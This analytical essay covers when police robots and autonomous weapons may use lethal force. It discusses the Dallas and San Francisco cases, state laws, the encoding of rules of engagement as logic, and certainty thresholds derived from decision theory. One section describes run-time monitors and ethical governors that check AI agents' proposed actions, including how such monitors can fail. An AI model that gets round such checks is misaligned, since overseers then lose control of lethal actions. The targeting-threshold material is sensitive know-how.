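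Her second example is a man standing outside a shop in a street where thieves have been breaking into cars. Two officers speak to him, but he is wearing headphones under his hat and doesn't hear. He reaches into a sagging jacket pocket to turn down his music, they shout, and one of them shoots him as he pulls out his hand. Page would allow a rule permitting this shot only if the government published data showing that such gestures signal deadly attacks often enough for the rule to save enough lives to justify it. Police culture would also have to value civilians' lives at least as highly as officers'. She argues that the United States currently meets neither condition, citing police training that teaches recruits that their first duty is to get home safely, and the lack of official data.

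In the third, harder case, a man resisting arrest kicks an officer in the shins, asks if he wants to fight and then makes an ambiguous movement, so he seems to have brought the risk on himself. Page still opposes a general permission to shoot, partly because people resist for reasons other than wanting to kill, such as anger at repeated unjustified stops or fear of losing a job after a wrongful arrest. She suggests that gestures during some arrests may therefore be less dangerous than police assume. This is the weakest part of her case, since an officer being kicked cannot tell whether the man means to kill, and she offers no measurements, though she says the claim could in principle be checked.

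### What changes for a robot

If robots had replaced the officers in the classroom experiment, about half the exchanges would have left a wax mark on a machine instead of a person. A robot that meets the man with the headphones can wait until his hand comes out of his pocket. It can also move closer, or stand in a doorway and let a suspect shoot at it. Waiting improves its sensitivity, and a miss means only a repair, so its operators can set a much stricter criterion for shooting.

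Page's argument about human officers applies even more strongly to robots. She asks how to divide a risk of death fairly between an officer and a civilian. When a robot confronts the civilian alone, no officer is at risk, so even a fairly high chance that the civilian is reaching for a gun doesn't justify killing him. A department that let the robot shoot to save itself would value equipment above a life.

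The change could affect a large share of cases. Page cites legal scholar Franklin Zimring's finding that in over 95% of killings by police, officers used lethal force to protect police lives. Zimring did not separate officers protecting themselves from those protecting colleagues, and using a robot removes only the need for self-protection.

The justification for force still holds when other people are in danger. The customers in Page's bank can still die if a robot waits too long. A hostage-taker holding a lowered gun beside his captive may need only a third of a second to raise it and fire, and a robot across the room can't block that shot. An officer standing next to the robot is in the same danger as the officers in the experiment. The justification for lethal force therefore depends partly on how a commander deploys the robot. Sending it in alone may remove the need for lethal force,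 but the self-defence argument applies again if four officers go in behind it.

Officers are permitted to shoot early because people take time to react. A machine that could recognize a rising gun and fire within 100 milliseconds could wait for the gun to move and still usually fire first, so there would be less justification for letting it shoot at an ambiguous gesture than for letting an officer do so. That speed would be worthless if the machine often mistook phones for guns. A remotely operated robot lacks this advantage, because its operator has ordinary human reactions and may also be watching delayed video.

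### Defence of the unit and of equipment

Troops may usually defend their unit as well as themselves, so a robot guarding a patrol or a ship's crew has people to defend. In war, an army often doesn't need to invoke self-defence, because enemy soldiers are already lawful targets and a civilian who attacks a military robot is probably taking a direct part in hostilities.

Self-defence matters more on a peacetime patrol, when hostile intent may be the only ground for force. Suppose a speedboat heads straight for a warship and ignores warnings. The commander may have to fire before knowing whether the driver is an attacker with a bomb or a careless fisherman, because the crew could die. If the same boat heads for an uncrewed vessel with nobody nearby, the worst likely result is the loss of the vessel. Using the crewed ship's firing distance for the uncrewed one would risk killing fishermen to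 save equipment.

Police rules generally prohibit killing to protect a machine. A Cleveland policy that Page quotes permits deadly force only against an imminent threat of death or serious physical harm "to an officer or another", and Philadelphia bans shooting to defend property. Attacking a police robot with a hammer is a crime, but under either policy the damage alone doesn't justify shooting the attacker, however expensive the robot is. San Francisco's police paid about $268,000 for one of theirs.

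Damaging a robot can still endanger people. A man might be pulling a loaded weapon off the robot, or smashing a machine that is shielding a wounded officer. Lethal force could then be justified, but only by the threat to those people, and that threat must be imminent. Losing a robot does not justify shooting anyone if the loss would only leave officers less well protected the following week.

### Dallas and San Francisco

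On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot dead five police officers during a rally in downtown Dallas. After negotiating with him, police killed him by sending a remotely operated robot close to him and detonating the pound of C4 explosive it carried. According to KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting*, this was a first for an American police department. The police chief, David Brown, said he chose the robot because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the continuing threat to officers.

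Brown's reason for using the robot was to defend other people, not the robot itself. The robot did not have to discriminate, because the police knew whom they were attacking. Whether the killing was necessary remains open to argument. Officers used the robot to kill Johnson without approaching him, but keeping their distance might also have let them wait longer. A grand jury declined to bring charges in January 2018. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) noted that the authorities had not released the ballistic reports or the transcripts of the negotiations. Those records would help outsiders judge whether waiting was realistic.

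San Francisco tried to decide in advance when police robots could use deadly force. A California law, AB 481, requires police to get approval from elected officials for military-style equipment, including remotely controlled robots. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that allowed robots to use such force. Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) quotes the draft, which required an imminent risk to the lives of the public or officers that "outweighs any other force option available". Protecting the robot itself was not a ground for deadly force. The wording was poor, however, because it is unclear how a risk can outweigh an option.

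*San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) was more exact about who could authorize such a use, naming three senior officers. The department had no plans to fit robots with guns, but wanted to be able to use them to deliver an explosive charge to breach a building or incapacitate a dangerous person.

After a week of protest, the supervisors unanimously reversed the decision and sent the question back to a committee. Some felt that the public had too little time to discuss it, according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) now states: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." An auditor can check compliance with this rule far more easily than with the earlier draft. The rule restricts how police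 use ground robots but not what the robots can carry. The department still owns two robot attachments that use a shotgun shell and a tube of water to break open suspicious packages.

The ban appears to have held. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still cites the 2023 policy. It records seven operations in which officers used small throwable robots to locate suspects and calm incidents, and it records no injuries.

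### Laws on armed police robots

By 2017 seven states, including Maine, Oregon and Virginia, had barred police from using armed drones, according to a CBS News count. More recent bills often don't cover the police. The Illinois General Assembly's *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (2026), a February bill, would forbid private people and organizations to arm drones. In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader ban on weaponized robots with no police exception, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal weapons to drive armed suspects out of a building, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024).

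The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants to prohibit that. In June, Guariglia warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (2026) that legislators had little time left to act. EFF considers San Francisco's rule too narrow and argues that a ban should cover both drones and ground robots, and include pepper spray and stun weapons as well as lethal force. Newsom's example is a serious objection, since a robot with pepper spray might end a siege without anyone dying. But a weapon that puts no officer at risk may tempt police to use force when they could wait.

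These rules mostly depend on whether a machine carries a weapon and who owns it, not on whether a person chooses the target. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a proposed state ban that covers both remotely controlled and autonomous machines but exempts the police and the military. As described, the exemption would let New York's police arm either kind.

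## Turning a rule into something a machine can execute

A robot driven by a person can operate under the written rules that person follows, but a weapon that selects its own targets needs the rules as conditions that software can evaluate. Drafters first have to choose a rule and write it as conditions. They then have to tie each condition to a sensor or a database and decide what the weapon does when the software can't determine whether a condition holds, and these two steps cause most of the trouble.

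### A rule that mostly translates

Suppose a commander wants to attack enemy self-propelled guns in a valley whose residents have mostly left. The order is to engage only vehicles of type T, inside area A, before time t, not on the no-strike list, with no civilian within r metres. As a logical expression, with x standing for any object the sensors pick up, it becomes:

Engage(x) only if Type(x) = T AND Inside(x, A) AND Time < t AND NOT Listed(x) AND NOT CivilianWithin(x, r)

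The system needs only a clock to check the time limit, but drafters still have to say whether the limit applies to release or impact. A munition released 20 seconds before the deadline that flies for 40 seconds will strike after it.

To check whether the vehicle is inside the area, the weapon works out its own position and adds the direction and distance to the vehicle. If the combined error can reach 30 metres, the software has to shrink the area by 30 metres on every side to be sure that the vehicle is inside. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the weapon may have no usable estimate of its own position.

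The no-strike list is a database of people, places and objects that forces must not attack. Sari notes that NATO's list can change during an operation. A weapon without a radio link keeps the copy it had at launch, so its list will omit a clinic that opens in a barn an hour later. If an entry gives only a location, drafters also have to decide how close a vehicle must be to count as listed.

Software infers a vehicle's type from sensor data. It compares the image or signal with stored features and produces a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the vehicle counts as a T.

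The civilian condition is the hardest to encode, because no sensor detects civilian status. A thermal camera detects warm bodies, including the gun's crew. Drafters could replace "civilian" with "person", but the weapon would then almost never attack a gun with its crew aboard. They could instead have the weapon ignore anyone on the vehicle, but it would then also ignore a civilian the crew had forced to ride along. Each version differs from the commander's order, and unless someone asks the commander, a programmer may end up choosing between them.

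### When a condition is unknown

Suppose fog hides the ground to the left of the gun. Many databases treat whatever they do not contain as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. If the software works this way, a search for civilians finds none, CivilianWithin becomes false, and NOT CivilianWithin becomes true, so the weapon fires because data about the hidden ground is missing.

A three-valued logic such as Stephen Kleene's avoids this by adding "unknown" to true and false. The opposite of unknown is unknown. Conditions joined by AND are true if all of them are true, false if any is false, and otherwise unknown. If the weapon may fire only when the result is true, it will not fire when fog leaves a condition unknown. The software also has to distinguish "searched the whole circle and found nobody" from "found nobody", so drafters must add a condition that the sensors have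 covered all the ground within r metres in the last few seconds.

Holding fire when a condition is unknown fits the law's presumption that a person or object is civilian if there is doubt. Sari argues that a machine can apply this presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether a reasonable commander would accept that level is a separate question about how the machine is programmed. Holding fire is not always safer, because a ship's crew may die if its gun holds fire whenever an incoming object's identity is uncertain. The default for unknown conditions is therefore part of the weapon's criterion, and a commander should choose it.

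### Adding hostile intent

Suppose the commander also wants the weapon to protect a convoy parked in the valley and adds permission to engage any vehicle "showing hostile intent". A programmer can easily write HostileIntent(x), but there is no sensor to connect it to.

The usual solution is a list of indicators of hostile intent, which the Sanremo handbook allows higher command to issue. The list might include a vehicle coming within 150 metres of the convoy at more than 15 metres a second after two warnings. The weapon can measure all of this, but it would be applying a rule about speed, distance and warnings rather than intent. A driver whose brakes have failed or a family fleeing shellfire would meet the test, while an attacker who drives up slowly and waves would not. A sentry with the same list can disregard it on seeing children in the back seat, but the software can't, because the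 list is its only definition of intent.

If the drafters don't use indicators, intent stays unknown and the weapon never fires under the clause. The clause can't be translated faithfully because it either has no effect or, with indicators, becomes a different rule.

A trained model could weigh hundreds of cues instead of three, much as people do. It might make fewer mistakes, but its definition of intent would depend on training examples that are hard to label, and an auditor could no longer read that definition. It would also still fail in some cases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reissued in 2026, says that a civilian stealing weapons from a military base keeps his protection from attack if he acts for personal gain but loses it during the theft if he means to help the enemy,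 and a camera could record the same movements in both cases.

Surrender raises a similar problem. The ICRC points out that states have not agreed on a single way to signal it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. In sensor readings, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to shoulder it.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets ten rules of engagement for a language model directing a checkpoint mission, and the first shows how easily drafters can hide this gap. It forbids violent force unless hostile intent is "confirmed by sensor evidence", but does not specify what evidence would confirm it. A second language model checks decisions against the rules and could catch a plan that cites no evidence, but it has no better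 information about a driver's intentions than the first model. The tenth rule is more useful: "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring." Applied strictly, it would rule out force in most of the cases where the first rule appears to allow it.

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) also separates intent from recognition. In its seven-step sequence for defending against drones, "designation of intent" comes after classification and identification. The paper suggests that machine learning could help with signal processing when detecting, tracking, classifying and identifying drones, but does not include intent among these steps.

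### Target profiles and limits

Engineers have already built weapons that apply the simpler conditions. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles while it searches for a target. Sari reports that, according to its maker, the Harpy flies to an area set before launch, searches for radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. If it finds a match, it dives onto the source, but it aborts if the radar switches off before impact, so it keeps checking the condition after it has chosen a target.

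Harpy's target profile is unusually good because the emission Harpy detects is also what makes the object an air-defence radar. Most profiles rely on less direct features. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb, uses a camera and software that learns the appearance of a target type beforehand. Appearance is only a proxy for military status, so the reliability of a match depends on how closely the two correlate. An operator normally assigns a particular target to each SPICE bomb. Rafael has said that the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target.

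Some target types are much easier to profile than others. The ICRC notes that the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine are unlikely to match those of a merchant ship. But a profile for ordinary utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily match the trucks in which civilians are fleeing. Better image recognition would not solve this, since both groups may be driving the same model of truck.

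Limits on area and time reduce the number of things a weapon could mistake for a target, but they do not improve its ability to recognize one. A weapon that searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre square for six hours covers 36,000 square-kilometre-minutes. One that searches a single square kilometre for ten minutes covers ten, and is therefore likely to encounter far fewer ambulances, farmers or surrendering soldiers. According to the ICRC, militaries use most existing autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and an operator supervises nearly all of these weapons in real time.

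### The ethical governor and run-time monitors

Drafters must also choose a default for situations that no rule covers. If the software allows everything the rules do not forbid, the weapon can fire in a case the drafters forgot. Allowing only what the rules permit makes it hold fire in such cases.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin used the second approach in his "ethical governor". He designed it in the late 2000s, and his team demonstrated it in simulation. One part of the robot's software proposes a lethal action, and the governor blocks it unless the encoded rules permit it. Musandu (2014), in *Humanitarian Algorithms*, described the governor as a "bottleneck" for lethal impulses that the robot has already generated. He proposed that the weapon instead start a lethal action only after complete verification. He compared the rules to a lock and the target's characteristics to the keys.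 But his rules included the owner's ethics and worldview, which are harder to encode than the law of war.

A separate governor can be much smaller than the software that interprets camera images, so engineers can inspect it more thoroughly. But it still depends on that software to identify objects. If the software labels a tractor as a gun, the governor will treat it as a gun, even though it applies its rules correctly.

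Newer run-time monitors use a similar arrangement for AI agents in general. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes languages in which testers write precise rules, such as which kinds of action need prior authorization. A checker applies these rules just before a model's output becomes a command to other software, and blocks any violation. A related design defines what the agent may do, verifies that policy mathematically before deployment, and then checks each proposed action against it.

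These methods suit a condition such as "no weapon release without a commander's code", because the checker can confirm that the code is present. Some guarantee compliance only with a certain probability, since the same agent may behave differently from one run to the next. A contract that an agent satisfies in at least 99.9% of runs would allow about ten violations in 10,000 runs. Researchers have begun to evaluate monitors on commercial products as well as benchmarks, but so far only in a narrow range of operating conditions.

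*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that steers a system back towards acceptable behaviour instead of only blocking its actions. The paper expresses social, legal and ethical rules as an abstract state machine, a mathematical model of the situations a system can be in and the moves between them. The enforcer software runs this model alongside the system. The paper includes a validated reference scenario but concerns autonomous systems in general, not weapons. Steering would matter for a munition already in flight, because its release can no longer be blocked. The software would need a safe alternative, such as turning the munition towards empty ground.

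### Rules of engagement as executable legal instruments

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes making the encoded rule itself a legal document. It describes "smart legal instruments", which pair ordinary legal wording with code. When an officer approved a mission plan in this form, its code would take effect. Before each act, software called a legal interlock would check the code and then allow the act, deny it or refer it to a named commander. For some kinds of engagement, the plan could require several officers to approve, each through a separate interlock.

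The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Its mission plan has four clauses that run on a dedicated onboard chip and two that run on a remote server. The chip tests every manoeuvre and blocks any that the clauses do not allow, even without a radio link. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of each decision. If the link does not return, the drone's authority ends at the limits set in the plan.

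The main benefit is a better record. After a wrongful strike, investigators could find out who approved the engagement, which version of the rules applied and what data the weapon used. This would help establish who was responsible, but it would not make a condition like hostile intent easier to sense. Blycha and colleagues warn that poor drafting "can cause more harm than it prevents", and they list empirical validation among their open questions. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, so their closest example to rules of engagement being executed is a drone that searches for lost climbers.

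### Which checks come after the last human decision

Even with a well-drafted rule, some checks must wait until the weapon has found a possible target. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one already checked. For the guns in the valley, the work divides as follows.

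| Part of verification | Before activation | After activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect intelligence on the valley and the enemy's guns | Search for actual vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | Check the intelligence sources; set the score that a match must reach | Compare each match with that score |
| Legal characterization | Decide that type T is a military objective | Nothing further, provided that the profile stays fixed |
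| Confirming the individual target | Impossible, because the weapon has not yet found a vehicle | Decide that this vehicle is a T; keep track of it until impact |

The last step is fairly simple for the Harpy, which recognizes the radar by its emission and attacks at once. A camera-guided weapon that searches for several types of vehicle must classify each vehicle by appearance, rank the candidates and follow the chosen one without confusing it with another. Sari notes that if the weapon also adjusts its own profiles while in use, it becomes less clear whether it is applying a human's legal decision or remaking it.

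The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, a judgement that "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, people must make that judgement by then. On this view, the attack begins at activation, and the commander must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area it occurs, for as long as the weapon is active.

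Sari objects that when a weapon is activated, there is no particular object to verify. If a person had to make every legal assessment beforehand, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim that. He also doubts that technical tasks can be separated cleanly from legal ones, because matching a sensor reading to a profile already carries out part of the legal duty.

The ICRC's position is more coherent than this suggests. A commander can judge a general statement, such as "anything in this valley before six o'clock that matches the profile will be a lawful target", without knowing which vehicle will turn up. If the statement is true, it covers each individual vehicle too. But it is hard to be sure the statement is true, because a tractor that matches the profile by mistake would make it false, and only the weapon would be there to detect the mistake. Sari's account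 more accurately describes this task of detecting mistakes, while the ICRC's explains why a commander should leave as little of it as possible to the weapon.

Sari and the ICRC differ more sharply on how much a better machine could take over. Sari thinks the law requires people to verify a target, other things being equal, where they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine. But if waiting for human verification would destroy the military advantage, he would let commanders delegate all four parts to a sufficiently capable machine. The ICRC thinks some of these judgements cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile, however good the machine is.

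Proportionality requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, which nobody can do before knowing what the target is and who is near it. Sari sees three ways to handle this after the weapon is activated. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person and wait for a decision, which is slow and needs a communications link. It can make the assessment itself, which he considers beyond current AI. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The condition "no civilian within r metres" takes the last approach, replacing a judgement about excessive harm with a distance. This makes the rule easier to check but stricter than the law, which sometimes permits attacks that endanger civilians.

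### Correct rules with wrong inputs

The central objection to all these methods is that a formally correct rule can still produce a wrongful attack. Suppose engineers prove that a weapon never fires when its software reports a civilian within r metres. The proof remains valid even when the software fails to detect a civilian who is there. If the software misses one civilian in ten, the weapon will fire in about a tenth of the cases where one civilian is within that distance and every other condition for firing is met.

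Janssens and Middeldorp give two hypothetical examples from drone defence. In one, a start-up sells a radar system with good accuracy figures from both towns and countryside. Its developers trained it only on fixed-wing drones, and nobody told the buyer. At a public event, the attackers use a drone with rotors, and the radar misses it. In the other, a military sets a minimum accuracy of 85%. The manufacturer meets it by using data from clear weather and dry ground, and through some manipulation by an employee. During a hailstorm, the system triggers too early, the commander responds at the wrong moment, and the real attack destroys the base before the defenders can reload.

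An encoded rule requiring a detector with at least 85% accuracy would have passed the second system. Janssens and Middeldorp conclude that an accuracy rate matters less than whether it can be trusted, and want developers to register their study designs in advance. Registration would expose gaps in the data, but engineers would still have to make the rule account for them. For example, the rule could require the weather to be within the range covered by the training data, and treat the detector's output as unknown otherwise.

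Evaluative terms may have no correct input. A better camera can reduce the number of civilians a weapon fails to detect, but it can't determine whether the harm to them would be "excessive" or whether another precaution was "feasible". Someone could assign numbers to deaths and military gains and have the weapon compare them. The arithmetic would be exact, but choosing the numbers would be a moral and legal judgement, probably made long before the attack.

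### Narrowing the mission

The best reply to this objection is to narrow the mission until it depends only on conditions the weapon can check. In the valley, the commander would drop the clause on hostile intent, limit the targets to one distinctive type of gun, shrink the area and shorten the time. If people might still be there, the weapon would hold fire if it detected anyone outside the vehicle.

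The ICRC wants to make this approach compulsory. In August 2026 it recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its position paper also calls for limits on the area, duration and scale of use. The weapons would be used only where civilians are absent, and under the supervision of people able to intervene. This restriction on targets would rule out attacks on the propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

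Narrowing still requires judgement, because someone has to decide that the valley is empty enough and that destroying the guns is worth the risk. But people make these decisions before launch, with more information and time than the weapon will have. The guarantee also holds only while the facts behind it remain true, so it may lapse at four o'clock if the residents start to come home.

These restrictions make the weapon less useful. It can't protect the convoy from an ordinary car or attack ammunition trucks of a common civilian model, and an enemy can defeat it by parking beside a school. Sari accepts that breaking off an attack at any sign of civilian risk would greatly reduce a weapon's usefulness, and adds that avoiding all damage to civilian property would be harder still. The restrictions hardly limit navies in missile defence, but an army fighting in a city would get much less out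 of a weapon bound by them.

If drafters removed everything a machine cannot check from a typical police rule on deadly force, only some of the prohibitions would remain, because the grounds for using such force concern what a person is doing or about to do. ICRC (2026) warns that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The remaining prohibitions could still be useful on a robot that an officer operates. For instance, a monitor could enforce Philadelphia's ban on firing from a moving vehicle by blocking the trigger whenever the robot's wheels are turning, while the officer remains responsible for judging the threat.

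## How certain a decision to use force must be

The score a vehicle must reach before a camera-guided weapon fires at it depends on how certain the decision must be. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. Almost every attack involves some doubt, so the rule would forbid most attacks if the slightest doubt triggered the presumption. Governments disagree about how much doubt should rule out an attack.

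### National standards

Most military manuals repeat the Protocol's wording with small changes, according to law professor Arthur van Coller's survey in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series in West Point's Articles of War. A few governments also describe the certainty they require, and Sari compares their wordings with the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol.

| Source | Certainty required |
|---|---|
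| Red Cross commentary | Even "slight doubt" obliges planners to seek more information |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| Britain | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest and genuine belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" |

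Of these standards, only Norway's translates directly into a probability, which is anything over 50%. Suppose a drone crew watches a man digging beside a road and thinks it 70% likely that he is planting a bomb. That would satisfy Norway's basic test, although its manual also calls for weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts note in the same Articles of War series. Few people would call 70% "reasonable certainty". A British crew would have to decide whether a 30% chance of killing a road worker is "substantial", and the British manual adds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Under the Red Cross commentary, the crew would keep watching, which is sensible if they have time. Sari reports that many lawyers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

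In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the law professor Adil Haque listed France and Britain under "substantial doubt", and Spain among the states that rule out an attack if there is any doubt. Governments also change their positions. The American manual denied that attackers had any legal duty to presume civilian status until July 2023, when a revision adopted the presumption. The revised text still rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof" and says commanders should decide in good faith.

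Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, objects in Articles of War that good faith normally describes a state of mind. In his example, a commander honestly believes he is attacking a military target, but no reasonable commander would. The manual leaves it unclear whether that commander has broken the law. The standard is even harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, which has no honest beliefs. An investigator could only assess whether the people who chose its settings acted in good faith.

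American rules of engagement in Iraq defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty", and a stricter 2013 policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* distinguishes being sure that a particular man is present from being sure that he is a lawful target. Face recognition could help only to establish that he is present.

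### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that no single threshold exists. In their view, an attacker may accept more doubt as the target becomes more valuable, and less as the harm from a mistake grows. If a strike would disrupt enemy command in the middle of a battle, it may be lawful despite a significant chance of misidentification. The same doubt could rule out a strike on a low-level fighter. The law already balances these considerations when it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and Schmitt and Schauss apply the same approach to identifying the target. They express it as an inequality:

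value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

A standard result from decision theory turns this idea into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is a threat, Cw the cost of wrongly using force and Cm the cost of wrongly holding back. Correct decisions cost nothing. Using force is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Force has the lower expected cost when:

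(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

Adding p × Cw to both sides and dividing by Cw + Cm gives:

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

The threshold depends only on how bad wrongly using force is relative to wrongly holding back. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly using force is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

Schmitt and Schauss's inequality reduces to this rule if a strike is equally likely to kill the person whether or not he is a real target, and if killing a real target is sure to have the desired effect. They stress that the second condition often fails, since some armed groups quickly replace a dead leader. If his death has only an even chance of disrupting the group, the expected loss from sparing him is halved. If the loss from killing the wrong person was 10 times the loss from sparing a real target,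 it is then 20 times as large, and the threshold rises to about 95%.

For a robot that faces a suspect alone, the threshold approaches 100%, because wrongly holding back may cost no more than a repair.

The formula compares firing now with not firing at all, but the system can often keep watching before it decides. Even when p is above the threshold, waiting is better if ten more seconds would probably settle the question at little risk to anyone.

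### The case for a floor

Suppose a commander thinks that letting an enemy leader escape would be nine times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake. The threshold for firing is then a 1/10 probability that the target is the leader, so the commander could fire at a man who is almost 90% likely to be a civilian.

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects balancing for this reason. He argues that soldiers must never intentionally kill someone unless they reasonably believe the person is a combatant. In his Just Security article, he describes this minimum as "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". Above the minimum, he still lets the required certainty depend on the stakes, but he also gives weight to the moral difference between killing someone and failing to prevent a death.

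Schmitt and Schauss summarize his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he only needs to be "reasonably confident" of that. If they seem about to attack many more people, a reasonable belief is enough.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) also supports a floor but sets it at a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually take to mean more than 50%. It argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die if he applies it again above the floor.

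Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law, and that their own approach better reflects what governments and the ICRC have said. They accept only a much lower minimum certainty, which rules out attacks based on speculation. Their account may describe existing law more accurately, but Haque has found a serious problem with using it as a rule for killing people. Commanders may overrate the value of a target they have spent weeks hunting, and without a minimum certainty, a high enough value would justify firing at almost anyone.

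A programmer could combine the two approaches by requiring p to exceed both the floor and Cw / (Cw + Cm). The floor makes less sense for objects with nobody inside. If a ship's radar detects something that is 30% likely to be a missile and otherwise almost certainly a drone, the ship's gun should fire, because shooting down a drone by mistake would do little harm and letting a missile through could kill the crew.

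Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by Corn that ties the required certainty to the type of target. He would require the equivalent of reasonable suspicion for enemy troops and equipment, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to have joined the fighting. Unconventional targets far from active hostilities would need something like clear and convincing proof. A weapon could store a threshold for each tier, although someone would first have to turn these legal phrases into numbers.

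### Who would choose the costs

How certain a system must be before using force depends on how many missed attackers are judged to be as bad as one dead bystander. An engineer can calculate the required certainty from that number but has no special authority to choose the number. In an army, the government would have to choose it, or at least set limits within which a commander could adjust it for a mission. For police, legislators or other elected officials should choose it, and the chief should apply it.

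No army or police force is known to publish such costs. Schmitt and Schauss, who wrote the inequality, warn against applying it mechanically because nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of police work in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), holding that probable cause cannot be reduced to percentages.

Publishing a threshold would also carry military and political risks. According to Nasu and Watts, the American manual used to warn that even a presumption of civilian status could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A published figure would help fighters judge how ambiguous they need to look. It would also be hard to defend in public, because a government that sets the threshold at 91% accepts that about one in eleven people attacked at exactly that level of certainty will be harmless.

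If a weapon fires when the probability that its target is lawful passes a threshold t, that setting implies that a wrongful killing is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss, even if nobody has discussed the ratio. The ratio is 4 at an 80% threshold and 99 at a 99% threshold. Sari notes that people fix the required level of certainty before they launch a weapon such as the Harpy, so an auditor with access to the settings could ask them to justify the ratio. The calculation is valid only if the weapon's score is a real probability, which it usually isn't.

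### Base rates

Suppose a detector flags 99% of armed people and 1% of unarmed people. In a crowd of 100,000 that includes 100 armed people, it flags 99 of the armed people and 999 of the unarmed ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

In general, if b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

(h × b) / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

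The same detector gives very different results in different places.

| Share of people who are armed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

With a cost ratio of 10 to 1, an alarm from this detector would pass the 91% threshold only where at least about one person in ten was armed. For an alarm to pass in the original crowd, the detector could flag at most about one unarmed person in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate. Even then, the alarm would not show that the person was a lawful target, because it indicates only that they are armed.

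The base rate of valid targets changes when commanders move a weapon, even if its hardware and software stay the same. A detector that performed well over an empty stretch of sea could produce mostly false alarms over a town. The ICRC sees a trend towards looser limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them.

Further evidence can make it more certain that a person is armed. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear if the person is armed than if he isn't. For the detector's alarm, this is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. Before the alarm, the odds that a person in the crowd is armed are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of about 1 to 10. A second alarm from an equally good but independent sensor would multiply them by 99 again, to about 10 to 1, roughly the 91% threshold. But two cameras are rarely independent, because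 an umbrella that looks like a rifle in one camera's image will often look like a rifle in the other's.

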